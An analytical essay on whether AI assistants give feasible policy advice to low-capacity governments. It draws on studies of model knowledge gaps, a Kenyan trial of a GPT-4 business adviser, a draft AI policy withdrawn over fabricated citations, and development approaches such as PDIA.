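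The models did even worse when the researchers asked about Nigeria in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. Letting them answer in English made almost no difference, so the errors didn't come just from difficulty writing in those languages.

The test may exaggerate the gap, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single 2024 survey whose final report appeared in 2025. A model that hadn't learned from that report would fail most of the questions. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did equally badly on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions were about it.

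Afolabi and colleagues' wider test of Claude Opus 5, conducted in English, covered all 54 African countries. The model correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% of questions about culture, but only 26% of questions about official statistics. The researchers suspect that the form of the information matters. Books and news articles repeat a president's name in ordinary sentences, while a fertility rate may appear mainly in a table in a long report.

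The number of auditors in a revenue authority is a specialized statistic, more like a country's fertility rate than its president's name. A model could therefore write fluently about a country's politics but be unable to give the number of people who work in its tax office. The World Bank's *Large language models could democratize data use* adds that many poorer countries have rich data that are fragmented or not digital. It doesn't measure how this affects models, but a model can't have learned from a staff list that exists only on paper.

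The gap is smaller on other subjects. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, eight of nine models were more accurate about high-income regions than low-income ones, but by less than six percentage points. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors for poorer countries, but differences in income per person accounted for only 11–27% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

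### Do models know which states are weak?

An adviser who doesn't know the staffing of a tax office may still know that the state is weak. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate the power of the state in 12 countries, decade by decade up to 2020. On the scale, 0 means that no effective central authority exists, and 10 means that the state reaches into every part of society. For each decade, the model first listed the main events and then gave a score. These are Claude Opus 4.8's final scores for six of the countries:

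| Country | State power |
|---|---|
| India | 8.5 |
| Zambia | 6.0 |
| Colombia | 5.7 |
| DR Congo | 3.2 |
| Somalia | 2.6 |
| Lebanon | 1.9 |

The order is plausible, although Songhori had expected Zambia to rank as a weak state. He checked the scores against expert ratings from V-Dem, a large project that assesses countries' political systems. For most countries, the two sets of scores hardly matched in how they changed over time. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the V-Dem rating he used covers only a state's control of its territory, which is much narrower than what the models scored. A close match wouldn't have proved much either, because the models were probably trained on text that includes the V-Dem ratings.

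Like any national rating, these scores are a poor guide to how well a particular service works. India scores 8.5 even though surveys have found many teachers absent from its rural schools.

Models' ratings may also be out of date. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, to rate 171 countries on 53 V-Dem indicators for 2023. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of V-Dem's experts (1 would be perfect agreement), no better than the much older GPT-4o. All the models they tested did worse where the experts' rating had changed since the previous year, which suggests models rely partly on a country's reputation. The indicators measure democracy, but if models also rely on reputation when rating state capacity, they could underrate a tax office that has recently improved or overrate one in decline.

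### Knowing and applying

If a model rates the Congolese state at about 3 out of 10, it has good reason to doubt a plan for linked tax databases there. To find out whether it applies that knowledge, researchers could give it these requests in separate conversations:

- Explain isomorphic mimicry.
- List the obstacles to electronic invoicing in Kananga.
- Draft a plan to raise more tax revenue in Kananga.

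If the model did well on the explanation and the list, but its plan still relied on electronic invoices and ignored the obstacles, the cause would be its default behaviour rather than ignorance. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Older models often failed to apply concepts they could define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and misjudged about 28% of the examples they were shown. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. Newer models may do better, and writing verse takes skills that aren't needed to notice a shortage of auditors.

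Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in social customs in *The Culture Within*. They gave three open models 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as a host receiving a wrapped present at a party. The models chose the local custom from two options 76–87% of the time when the question named the country. They recommended it only 58–75% of the time when they gave advice in their own words.

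Guessing could explain why the models chose the correct custom from two options more often than they recommended it. A model that could identify the custom in 51% of cases and guessed in the rest would choose correctly about 76% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the three models could identify the custom in roughly 51–75% of cases, about as often as they recommended it.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers added a false statement about the local custom to the question, for example that people in Indonesia open presents immediately. The share of advice that fitted the real custom fell to 16–43%. When they prevented two of the models from using the false statement while writing their answers, the share recovered to 58% and 67%, about the same as without the statement. The false statement had overridden correct knowledge that these two models already had.

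Something similar could happen with policy advice. If an official writes that the country is ready for electronic invoices, a model might plan for them even if it could have listed the obstacles.

### What the question leaves out

When an official doesn't mention the 40 auditors, the model has to ask about the staff, give a general answer or make an assumption about them. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested a simpler version of this problem by giving seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. With no further instructions, about 24% of the answers to English prompts described American institutions. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. Adding an instruction to give a single best answer raised the American share to 74.5%.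 The same prompts in Chinese more often produced answers about China.

Generic answers can contain capacity assumptions too. Wang and Suresh classified an answer as generic if it didn't point to any particular country. A description of how "most tax authorities" select audits by risk could meet that definition and still assume that a tax authority has years of digital tax returns.

Arif and colleagues also found a default towards English-speaking countries. When the question named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22–26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7–9 points. But the default isn't always Western. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors that models wrote with and without a named culture. For success and freedom, the metaphors written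 without a named culture were sometimes closer to those written for a non-American culture than to those written for American culture.

Missing details may not be the whole problem, because models sometimes overlook details they are given. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) asked models for advice on computing careers in ten African countries. Almost all the models recommended cloud platforms that need strong technical infrastructure, even though the prompts named the country. This result isn't decisive, because a country's name is only a hint about its infrastructure. The household investment study described earlier is stronger evidence, because its models failed to account for debts and assets stated in the question.

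Researchers sometimes leave state capacity out of their questions as well. Chupilkin told models that they were a minister in "Country X" and asked them to score a proposed reform. The prompt listed the reform's projected effects on outcomes such as unemployment and inflation, which assumed that the government could carry it out. The models had to reply with a single number, so they could not ask whether the government had the capacity to do so.

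### What raters reward

Suppose preference training includes two answers to the official's question. One lists five well-explained measures, and the other recommends a higher registration threshold and asks how the office stores its returns. A rater with a few minutes and no experience of tax offices can tell that the first answer is more complete, but not that the office couldn't carry out most of it. If many raters prefer the first answer for this reason, the model learns to write longer plans.

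Evidence about reform plans in particular is missing. Specialists in the Chinese study doubted how practical DeepSeek-R1's proposals were but still ranked them above those of human researchers. AI raters may have a similar weakness, since the model that judged the Romanian justifications gave higher scores to longer answers.

The closest evidence on training comes from *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026). It tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency phone number is. In languages other than English, the models' responses included the American answer 50% of the time, although that answer was correct for the local country only 26% of the time. Many of these responses gave the local answer and added the American one.

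Mor-Lan and colleagues compared some open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The trained versions gave the American answer more often and listed more answers per question. Models with larger increases in total answers generally had larger increases in American ones (a correlation of 0.95). The researchers suggest that training encourages models to be helpful by offering more options, and that the models tend to choose the United States as the extra option.

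Part of that correlation is automatic, because a longer list is more likely to include any particular answer. But the same applies to policy advice, where a plan with five measures is more likely than a plan with one to include something the office can't do. Instruction training also includes imitating sample answers, so the result can't be attributed to raters' preferences alone.

### Do human advisers do the same?

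Models have learned from the reports of consultants and aid agencies, so a model that recommends demanding reforms may be reproducing its sources accurately. But similar advice wouldn't prove that it had copied them, because models and human advisers could arrive at the same advice under the same conditions. Both lack information about the office that would carry out the plan, and the people they advise find it hard to judge whether the plan is feasible.

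Ke and colleagues' study of Chinese social security is the only one described here that compares complete recommendations by models and humans. They attribute the models' weakness on feasibility to "frictionless assumptions" and a tendency to put coherent text ahead of practical implementation, but they didn't test this explanation.

*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports that V-Dem's human experts also had more difficulty assessing poorer and less democratic countries. The models' errors were more consistent. GPT-4o nearly always rated countries as less democratic than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 as more democratic. Models trained on similar text can therefore be wrong in opposite directions, which makes it less likely that they are just repeating what human advisers think.

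A fair human baseline depends on what the comparison is for. To test whether models are more careless than people, researchers should give a model and a consultant the same short question, let both ask for more information, and answer their requests in the same way. They could then count how many of each one's recommendations the office receiving the advice couldn't carry out.

To find out whether an assistant leaves officials better off, researchers should compare it with the help those officials can actually get. For some that is a visiting aid mission, and for others a colleague, a web search or nothing. A consultant who spends two weeks in the revenue authority will see the room full of paper records, but few officials can hire a consultant whenever they have a question.

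Researchers could also give the model that consultant's notes. If it still recommended risk scores, missing information couldn't be the main reason.

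## What happens when people act on generic AI advice?

The best evidence on acting on an AI assistant's advice comes from small businesses. A shopkeeper who tries a new idea can usually see within weeks whether sales have improved, while a government may take years to find out that a reform has failed. In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and tracked their sales and profits. *Management Science* published the final results as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

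### A business adviser on WhatsApp

The owners' businesses included selling food and clothes, keeping chickens and running internet cafes. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for about a year. Profits averaged about 19,600 Kenyan shillings a month, roughly $120. The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive an assistant on WhatsApp built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which people seldom read.

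The researchers had already tried to fit the assistant to its users. They spent months on its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any question. The prompt told the model that it was advising Kenyans with limited resources and should learn about the business, offer three to five easy strategies, and avoid "high-tech or costly solutions". The researchers note that with these instructions GPT-4 would suggest asking relatives or forming a *chama*, an informal cooperative, when it might otherwise advise a small trader to look for venture capital.

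Over the following two months, the owners answered four surveys about their sales and profits. The last column below gives the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Owners | Effect of access to the assistant | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | None detectable | 0.32 |
| Weaker half before the trial | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
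| Stronger half before the trial | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.09 |

The harm to weaker businesses is therefore better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The trial was too small to rule out a slight average benefit. The owners reported their own figures, and two months is too short to show whether they later dropped the ideas that didn't work. The trial used GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models.

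### Why did the weaker businesses do worse?

The researchers changed their answer to this question. In the February 2024 version of the paper, they suggested that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. They used a computer to score each question by how close its meaning was to that of a question from a business in deep trouble. One owner asked what to do about a shop that was going bankrupt, while another had 20,000 shillings to spend on a second location. But when the researchers compared owners, the difference between the two halves was small and could have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

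A later working paper and the published article both drop this explanation. The article finds that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but used different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners cut prices and bought advertising, while stronger owners found ideas specific to their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet cafe rented out gaming accessories.

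The owners' descriptions of what they had changed provide some support. These are the approximate shares who mentioned discounts or advertising, with the figures for the assistant adjusted for how much each owner wrote:

| Owners | With business guides | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

The assistant seems to have made weaker owners more likely to try discounts and advertising, but only about as likely as stronger owners, who often used these tactics even without it, so the tactics can't have been bad for everyone. Weaker owners rarely mentioned the assistant when they explained their changes, although words from its advice appeared in their answers more often than chance would explain.

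The same suggestion could help one business and hurt another. For example, a trader who buys an item for 60 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 40. After a 10% discount, the trader earns 30 and has to sell a third more items to make the same profit. A trader who buys the item for 80 earns 20 before the discount and 10 after it, and has to sell twice as many.

The researchers conclude that stronger owners had the judgement to choose good advice. They may be right, but the trial can't separate poor judgement from a lack of money. It divided owners by past sales and profits, which also reflect how much money an owner can afford to lose. An owner with savings can survive a failed advertising campaign and try something else. The researchers also randomised access to the assistant, not which suggestions owners followed.

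Two conversations published in full suggest another difference. A milk seller from the weaker half had lost customers after raising prices. The assistant suggested discounts, loyalty points and small gifts, then other dairy products. It said these need proper storage but didn't ask whether the seller had any. The seller couldn't find a reliable supplier, customers disliked the new products, and yoghurt failed. The assistant then proposed selling ice cream or making cheese, which it said would need "minimal equipment and skills".

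The owner of a fast-food stall near a bus terminus, who was in the stronger half, objected to the assistant's first suggestions because new dishes would raise prices for customers with little money and community events would be expensive. The assistant then suggested cheaper versions, such as a paper loyalty card and dishes made from local ingredients. The owner later tried one special meal and reported fair returns. These are only two of several hundred users, but they show how much the advice depended on the user to state the conditions it had missed, as the official with 40 auditors would also have to do.

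### From shops to ministries

The trial's system prompt specified that users were Kenyan and had little money, but weaker owners still did worse. Governments may likewise gain little from telling an assistant that their country is poor if they don't also tell it about the paper tax returns. The trial didn't compare different prompts, though, so weaker owners might have done even worse without these instructions.

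Weak agencies, like weak businesses, may have little to spare. A large tax authority can assign ten analysts to a project that fails and still do its ordinary work, but one with 40 auditors might have to stop auditing. The trial didn't include any public agencies, so this is a conjecture based on the research on premature load bearing described earlier.

A shop owner can act on a suggestion the same afternoon, but a tax reform usually has to get past advisers, the budget office, the cabinet and parliament. This could prevent some mistakes, since any of them may notice that there is no staff to carry out the plan. But they may check only its legality and cost, or lack the information to do more. Vetoes can also stop good plans. In Honduras, the Supreme Court struck down the first version of a minimum tax that later raised revenue.

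However, a government may find it hard to undo a decision once it has acted. The milk seller could stop stocking yoghurt, but Kenya's government ended up making its 18,000 contract teachers permanent. Bad advice to a government can also hurt people who had no part in the decision. A shop owner who takes bad advice loses their own money, while a value added tax with no working refund system hurts exporters. A small error in advice to a government could therefore do more harm than a large one in advice to a shop.

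### Bangladesh's seven regulators

Bangladesh's 2026 draft policy on AI proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, a national language model, and an oversight committee with some of a court's powers. Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, argue in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that the state can't carry out the policy. They report that major government databases can't exchange data and that new regulators normally begin with officials on loan from other ministries. They expect one of the proposed bodies, a data authority, to start with about a dozen such officials, most with no background in machine learning.

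If all seven bodies started at that size, they would have 84 staff in total, and each body would have its own director, office and procedures. The European Union's AI Office has about 140 staff and works alongside national authorities in 27 countries. Even so, only eight of those countries had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

The draft fits the pattern of isomorphic mimicry, but it's too early to call it a failure. The government could create the bodies one at a time or combine them. Chowdhury and Das's forecast is based on how the bureaucracy has worked in the past, and they didn't estimate what each body would cost.

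There is no evidence that a language model wrote the Bangladeshi draft. An unworkable plan is poor evidence that anyone used AI to write it, because governments were making similar plans before assistants were widely available. Indonesia's AI strategy of 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, called for an ethics council that still doesn't exist, according to Chowdhury and Das. Rwanda's AI policy, approved in April 2023, was estimated to cost $76.5 million over five years, of which the government had raised $1.2 million that year, less than 2%.

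### Invented references and unworkable plans

According to Scroll.in, South Africa's draft AI policy, which contained fictitious references, is the first document a government has withdrawn over AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Scroll.in also reports that AI-generated text and citations have slipped into other official documents.

The policy had passed several checks that a shop owner doesn't have. The cabinet approved it in late March, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The minister later admitted, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026).

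Critics had questioned the policy's content before the false references became known. Polity's *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026) objected that the policy's seven new bodies would be added to existing regulators and might lack money and people. Daily Maverick (2026) pointed out that the existing regulators also had no capacity to audit machine learning. Tech Labari reports that the 86-page draft gave no budget for any of the new bodies and promised only to secure funding in the second year of a three-year plan.

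*Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment* (2026) defends the content of the country's draft AI policy. Its author took part in the consultations, and colleagues at the Global Center on AI Governance helped shape the draft, so this isn't an independent assessment. The essay describes several years of work with officials, academics and industry, and praises the draft for openly discussing weak institutions and unequal access to technology. If people developed the main proposals over those years, a model may have supplied only citations or supporting text. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the government calling the draft a "work-in-progress", so some missing details are unsurprising.

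Whether the redraft keeps all seven new bodies, and how the government plans to pay for them, will be a better guide to the policy's feasibility than the new references. Correct citations wouldn't provide money or auditors for those bodies, and a sensible proposal can contain a false citation. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the public will be able to comment on the redraft only after it has gone to the cabinet.

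Organisations that advise governments can make the same mistake with references. The World Bank took down a report after journalists asked about nonexistent sources it cited, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*. Such references are common in text from language models, but they don't prove that a model wrote them. Even if a model did, it may not have chosen the report's recommendations.

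### Will governments all adopt the same reforms?

If officials in many countries consult the same few models, their governments might adopt the same reforms and make the same mistakes. Suppose ten governments each choose a different reform, and each reform has an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten choose the same reform, and it either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance that all ten fail rises to 30%. The average number of failures is three in both cases, but when all ten choose the same reform, no government has a different one that the others could copy.

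Real reforms fall between these extremes, since the same tax can work in one country and fail in another. Similar policies also let neighbouring countries share software and training, and they give firms that trade across borders fewer systems to learn.

However, governments were already copying the same policy models, as in the African budget reforms Andrews surveyed. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked on AI policy with Germany's development agency, GIZ, and the United Nations agency UNESCO. Chowdhury and Das also report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that the strategy followed a Google report's recommendation to favour cloud computing. Researchers would have to measure any effect of language models against this existing similarity.

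A model also lacks some of the influence that aid agencies have. It can't make a loan conditional on a new law, so it can't apply the pressure that DiMaggio and Powell called coercive. An official can reject its first answer and ask for five alternatives without offending a donor. But a model can reach a district office that no consultant would visit, and an official there may not know that hundreds of other offices have received the same list.

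No study appears to have measured whether governments' reforms have become more alike because of AI. In the household investment study, recommendations varied more by model than by country. If advice on reform follows the same pattern, governments that use different models might adopt different policies for reasons unrelated to their needs.

The Kenyan trial suggests that similar advice doesn't always lead to similar decisions. Stronger owners who had the assistant used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "rabbit", to describe their changes than stronger owners without it. Weaker owners showed no such increase and turned more often to discounts and advertising. The evidence that the two groups differed in their use of uncommon words is weak. If governments behaved the same way, capable ministries would use a model to find options that suit them, while the weak agencies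 least able to handle a standard reform would converge the most.

Researchers could test this by comparing reform plans from before and after AI assistants became common, and checking whether plans from weaker agencies grew more alike than those from stronger ones. They would need to separate out plans funded by the same donor, which would probably resemble each other anyway.

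## What should advice to a weak state look like instead?

Development researchers have proposed three main alternatives to the standard list of reforms. The political scientist Merilee Grindle would recommend fewer reforms. The economist Dani Rodrik would recommend different ones, designed around problems the government can't soon fix. Supporters of problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) would help local officials design their own reforms instead of giving them a design.

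### Good enough governance

In 1997 the World Bank's annual *World Development Report* advised developing countries to attend to 45 aspects of governance. By 2002 the list had grown to 116, by Grindle's count in *Good Enough Governance* (2004). Some items overlapped, but the reports gave little guidance on which to do first, so a government with few capable staff could easily start dozens of reforms and finish none.

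Grindle's alternative is *good enough governance*, which means minimally acceptable performance by the government and civil society. Performance is good enough if it doesn't seriously hinder development and lets efforts to reduce poverty go ahead, even if it falls short of Denmark's. To choose among reforms, a government would ask which ones most help the poor, which ones other reforms depend on, which ones it can finish soon, and who will resist them.

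Some historical evidence supports this approach. Grindle cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who found that many institutions now treated as preconditions for development were established after countries had already developed a good deal. The United States founded its present central bank only in 1913, when it was already a major industrial economy.

A small reform can also achieve some of what a large one would. In Nicaragua and Bolivia, communities became better able to hold teachers to account once they controlled resources that the teachers valued. Giving them this control took much less effort than decentralising the whole school system.

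Some reforms make others harder to carry out. From 1985, Bolivian governments pushed contentious economic reforms through congress by giving jobs and favours to allied parties. Because those jobs were in the civil service, the governments could hardly clean it up at the same time.

Grindle's questions help an adviser shorten the list of reforms but not decide which ones to keep. In *Good Enough Governance Revisited*, Grindle (2011) concedes that the concept is not an adequate tool for working out what a particular place needs.

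### Second-best institutions

In *Second-Best Institutions*, Rodrik (2008) argues that governments should design institutions around the failures they can't remove soon, even if the result looks inferior to best practice. The title refers to the idea in economics that improving one part of an economy can make things worse when another part doesn't work and nobody can fix it.

Rodrik's first example is courts. Fewer than 10% of Ghanaian firms in one survey said they would go to court over a dispute with a supplier or client. Firms there protect themselves by dealing with people they know, inspecting goods before paying, and renegotiating when something goes wrong. Vietnamese firms also had little confidence in their courts and used much the same methods, yet Vietnam's economy grew by 8% a year. Rodrik says he doesn't know why these methods supported so much more business in Vietnam. Two countries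 can't settle the matter, but the comparison gives an adviser inclined to recommend court reform a reason to doubt that weak courts are holding Ghana back.

Court reform could even do harm. A supplier who depends on repeat business will stay honest if

value of keeping the customer > one-off gain from cheating + value of the next-best customers

Suppose these values are 100, 60 and 20. Cheating brings in 80, less than the 100 from staying honest, so the supplier stays honest. Then the courts improve slightly, and some buyers stop asking about a supplier's reputation because they expect to be able to sue. A known cheat can now find new customers worth 50, which raises the gain from cheating to 110. The supplier now does better by cheating, and buyers who still can't rely on the courts lose their protection. If the courts became good enough to make the supplier repay the 60, honesty would again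 be more profitable. The danger in this example comes from partial reform, and many reforms in weak states are only partly completed.

Rodrik suggests that a government could instead help firms share information about who delivers and who pays. It could also start court reform with new and foreign firms, which don't yet have trusted partners.

Second-best designs can also be easier to get past opponents. Mauritius created a special zone for exporters while continuing to protect its other industries from imports. The powerful owners of those industries would have blocked a general opening to trade, but they tolerated the zone.

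This reasoning has two risks. The first is that circumstances change. In the 1990s Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar by law, which restored confidence after years of high inflation. When Brazil devalued its currency, Argentine exports became uncompetitive, and the law prevented the government from devaluing in response. Argentina abandoned the law during the crisis that followed.

The second risk is that interest groups can misuse the argument. Rodrik defends moderate limits on new competitors, because an entrepreneur may never test whether canning pineapples is profitable if imitators would soon take the profits. Established canners could use the same argument to defend limits that only protect them. An adviser who recommends a second-best rule should therefore say which problem the rule works around and when the government should drop it.

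### Problem-driven iterative adaptation

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2013), in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, proposed a method in which local officials choose the problem, experiment, and learn from the results as they go. Harvard's Centre for International Development's *PDIA Toolkit* (2018) turns it into worksheets for teams. Suppose a district education office wants to reduce teacher absence. In outline, a team there would do the following:

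1. Agree on the problem. The team includes head teachers, a payroll clerk and someone from the teachers' union, and a senior official authorises its work. "We have no attendance system" only describes a missing solution. "On a normal day 300 of our 1,000 teachers are absent, and 12,000 children have no lesson" describes a problem that people will want to solve.
2. Break it into causes. The team visits schools and keeps asking why. It finds that 90 of the 300 are in town collecting their pay or running official errands, 60 are ill, 50 can't reach remote schools in the rain, and 100 have no good reason.
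3. Find where there is room to act. For each cause, the team asks whether it has the authority, whether the people affected would accept a change, and whether it has the staff and money. It can't dismiss anyone, because only the ministry can and the union would strike. It can change how teachers get their pay.
4. Try small steps. For one month, ten schools pay teachers by mobile phone and another ten move official errands to the afternoon.
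5. Review the results. The team counts absent teachers again, asks what went wrong, and then keeps, changes or drops each idea.
6. Repeat. The team reports to the senior official to keep that support, moves on to harder causes, and helps other schools adopt what worked.

A blueprint answer to the same question might recommend fingerprint clocks, automatic pay deductions, more inspectors and bonuses for good attendance. These measures depend on someone repairing the clocks, the payroll office being able to make deductions, and head teachers reporting their colleagues. They also suit a district where most absent teachers are shirking, but in the invented district only 100 of the 300 are. Clocks would not help teachers get to school on muddy roads.

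But a process answer can be just as generic. "Consult stakeholders, run a pilot and learn from it" fits any problem in any country and gives the official nothing specific to do. A useful answer would include what to count first, which causes have turned up elsewhere, and what other districts have tried. PDIA allows outside ideas. Andrews and Samji (2026) write in *Can Outsiders Help Build State Capability?* that technical knowledge matters but isn't enough, and that outsiders help most by coaching a team while it works.

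An AI assistant could do only part of that coaching, such as suggesting questions, helping design a tally sheet and keeping track of results. It wouldn't notice that the payroll clerk had stopped coming to meetings unless someone mentioned it, and Andrews and Samji believe much of the learning happens in small moments like this.

### Does PDIA work?

The most useful evidence comes from six African countries, where teams from finance ministries and related agencies used PDIA for eight months in 2018. The Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative (CABRI), a network of African finance ministries, ran the programme with Harvard's help. Lawson and Harris (2023), in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, followed the teams through interviews, observation and two surveys.

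| Country | Problem the team chose | Result by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Ministries left their investment budgets unspent | Guidelines and a budget line for feasibility studies, and higher spending |
| Lesotho | The finance ministry didn't know how much cash other ministries needed | Monthly account checks, a cash monitoring unit, many bank accounts closed |
| Liberia | Public investment got little money, and some of it went unspent | A commitment to allocate more, and a task force on the wage bill |
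| Côte d'Ivoire | Spending didn't achieve its intended results | No discernible progress |
| Ghana | Ministries overspent their budgets | No discernible progress |
| Nigeria | Primary health care had too little money | No discernible progress |

The Central African Republic had the clearest success. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of the domestically funded investment budget that was spent rose from 1% to 56% in health and from 17% to 40% in education. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the rise. The problem was also easier than the others, since ministries like to spend their budgets.

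The other two successes are less certain. Lawson and Harris see little risk of isomorphic mimicry because the teams mostly changed working procedures rather than laws. But a monitoring unit or task force can exist only on paper as easily as a law can.

Politics stopped some of the teams. Ghana's team discovered that senior officials had approved many of the overspends it was trying to prevent. Nigeria was recovering from a recession and had no money to add to the health budget. Time was also short. None of the three teams that failed to make progress managed to meet reliably every week, and Nigeria's team found this harder once work on the next year's budget began.

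Of the 24 participants who answered the final survey, 91% reported a significant improvement in working with others. People often say this about courses they chose to attend, but some participants in Liberia and Lesotho had already used the method on other reforms, which is better evidence of learning.

PDIA's advocates place great weight on this kind of learning. Andrews and Samji describe a team in Mozambique that worked for months on the lack of information in the justice system and produced an Excel spreadsheet. Donors thought the process was slow and the spreadsheet insignificant, but the coaches saw officials who had learned how to get permission, find resources and win over other agencies. In Sri Lanka, a team planning a tourism project learned to run its meetings without its leader and to work out which decisions needed political approval. The cabinet still hadn't approved the project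 by the end of the period described.

Better teamwork may well be valuable even before a reform succeeds. But if learning counts as success whatever happens to the reform, PDIA can hardly fail, especially when the people who designed the method also judge the learning. A stricter test would be whether the same officials later solve a different problem without a coach.

Andrews and Samji also warn that PDIA can itself turn into mimicry. Donors and consultants now sell innovation labs and problem-solving workshops, which are as easy to count as new laws. Andrews and Samji say they were unsure whether their own early workshops had made anyone more capable. The Harvard programme Building State Capability (2023) reports that it has trained and engaged over 3,500 people in 148 countries, but that figure does not measure results.

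In *Reforming PFM Institutions through PDIA*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) blog on public financial management (PFM), Allen (2017) concluded that "the jury remains out". He objected that the published successes came from countries unlike many developing ones, that problems were often hard to distinguish from their solutions, and that the method might offer a technical answer to political problems. He also wanted people with no stake in PDIA to assess it. Lawson and Harris have partly supplied such an assessment, which supports his point about politics.

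The wider evidence also has a selection problem. Rao (2014), in *Problem-driven iterative approaches and wider governance reform*, cites an analysis suggesting that successful reforms have mostly followed PDIA's principles, sometimes without acknowledging it. To learn whether the principles caused the success, we would also need to know how many failed reforms followed them.

The method costs less than a new computer system, but it takes up the time of officials who are already scarce. If six officials each gave it one day a week for 35 weeks, they would spend 210 working days, nearly a year's work for one auditor. The revenue authority with 40 auditors could spare the staff for one such team but probably not ten. It is also unclear how much of a large reform small teams can carry out. Lesotho's team could improve the way ministries forecast their cash needs, but Lawson and Harris expect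 that many countries would still need conventional technical help to bring all government money into a single treasury account, which requires new software and laws.

The evidence justifies trying PDIA where nobody knows the cause of a problem and a senior official will protect the team's time. It doesn't show that PDIA works better than conventional advice. Allen expects PDIA's tools to complement the conventional approach, which seems about right.

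### Which answer suits which question?

An adviser can combine the three approaches because they address different difficulties. If the official with 40 auditors has more good options than the staff can carry out, Grindle's questions help to choose among them. If an option needs something the authority lacks, such as reliable figures for firms' costs, Rodrik's approach is to use a substitute, such as the turnover tax. If nobody knows why so many firms fail to register, the authority should find out before adopting anything. And if a standard measure would work with the authority's existing staff and records, the adviser should recommend it.

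### Is tailored advice condescending?

An assistant that advises Denmark to rely on independent courts and Ghana to use lists of reliable suppliers might seem to be telling Ghanaians to settle for less. If thousands of officials got such answers, low expectations could become self-fulfilling. *How Good Governance Got a Bad Name*, from CIPE, an American organisation that promotes private enterprise and democracy, warns that delaying governance reforms can do serious harm. In *Good Governance*, Grindle (2008) also sees value in the ideal, calling it "a mighty beacon of what ought to be" for people who live with corruption and insecurity.

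Advice to a weak state can keep the same goal and change the next step. The revenue authority may want risk scores in ten years, and a good answer would explain how to start collecting the data now. Weak capacity isn't always a reason to choose something modest, as the pollution market in Surat showed. Still, a postponed reform can easily be dropped. The adviser can make that less likely by naming a condition for starting it, for example that the authority will introduce risk scores once its largest firms have filed digitally for three years.

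Another objection is that tailoring means judging an agency by its country. In 2004 Grindle herself sorted countries into groups. She thought that Haiti and Sierra Leone needed basic order first, that Ghana and Tanzania could start to expand public services, and that India and Brazil were ready for harder reforms such as transparent budgeting. These groups may help a donor plan its spending, but an assistant that used them to answer an official would underrate a strong agency in Sierra Leone and overrate a weak one in India.

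National scores would also have misled an adviser trying to predict which of the six African teams would make progress. On the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, the Central African Republic (−1.71) and Liberia (−1.31) had the lowest scores in the group, yet both their teams made progress. The teams from Ghana (−0.30) and Côte d'Ivoire (−0.62), the countries with the highest scores, made none. Six teams working on different problems are too few to show that weak states reform faster.

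An assistant can instead judge the particular agency, as the World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity* recommends. It can do this by asking every user the same questions. For example, "Are your tax returns digital?" is a reasonable and inoffensive question for both a small town in France and a ministry in Chad.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it can state its assumptions and let the user choose. For example, it might recommend risk scores for offices with several years of digital returns, and cruder selection by hand for the rest. This also addresses the worry about condescension, because the assistant hasn't hidden the ambitious option or decided for the country that it is out of reach.

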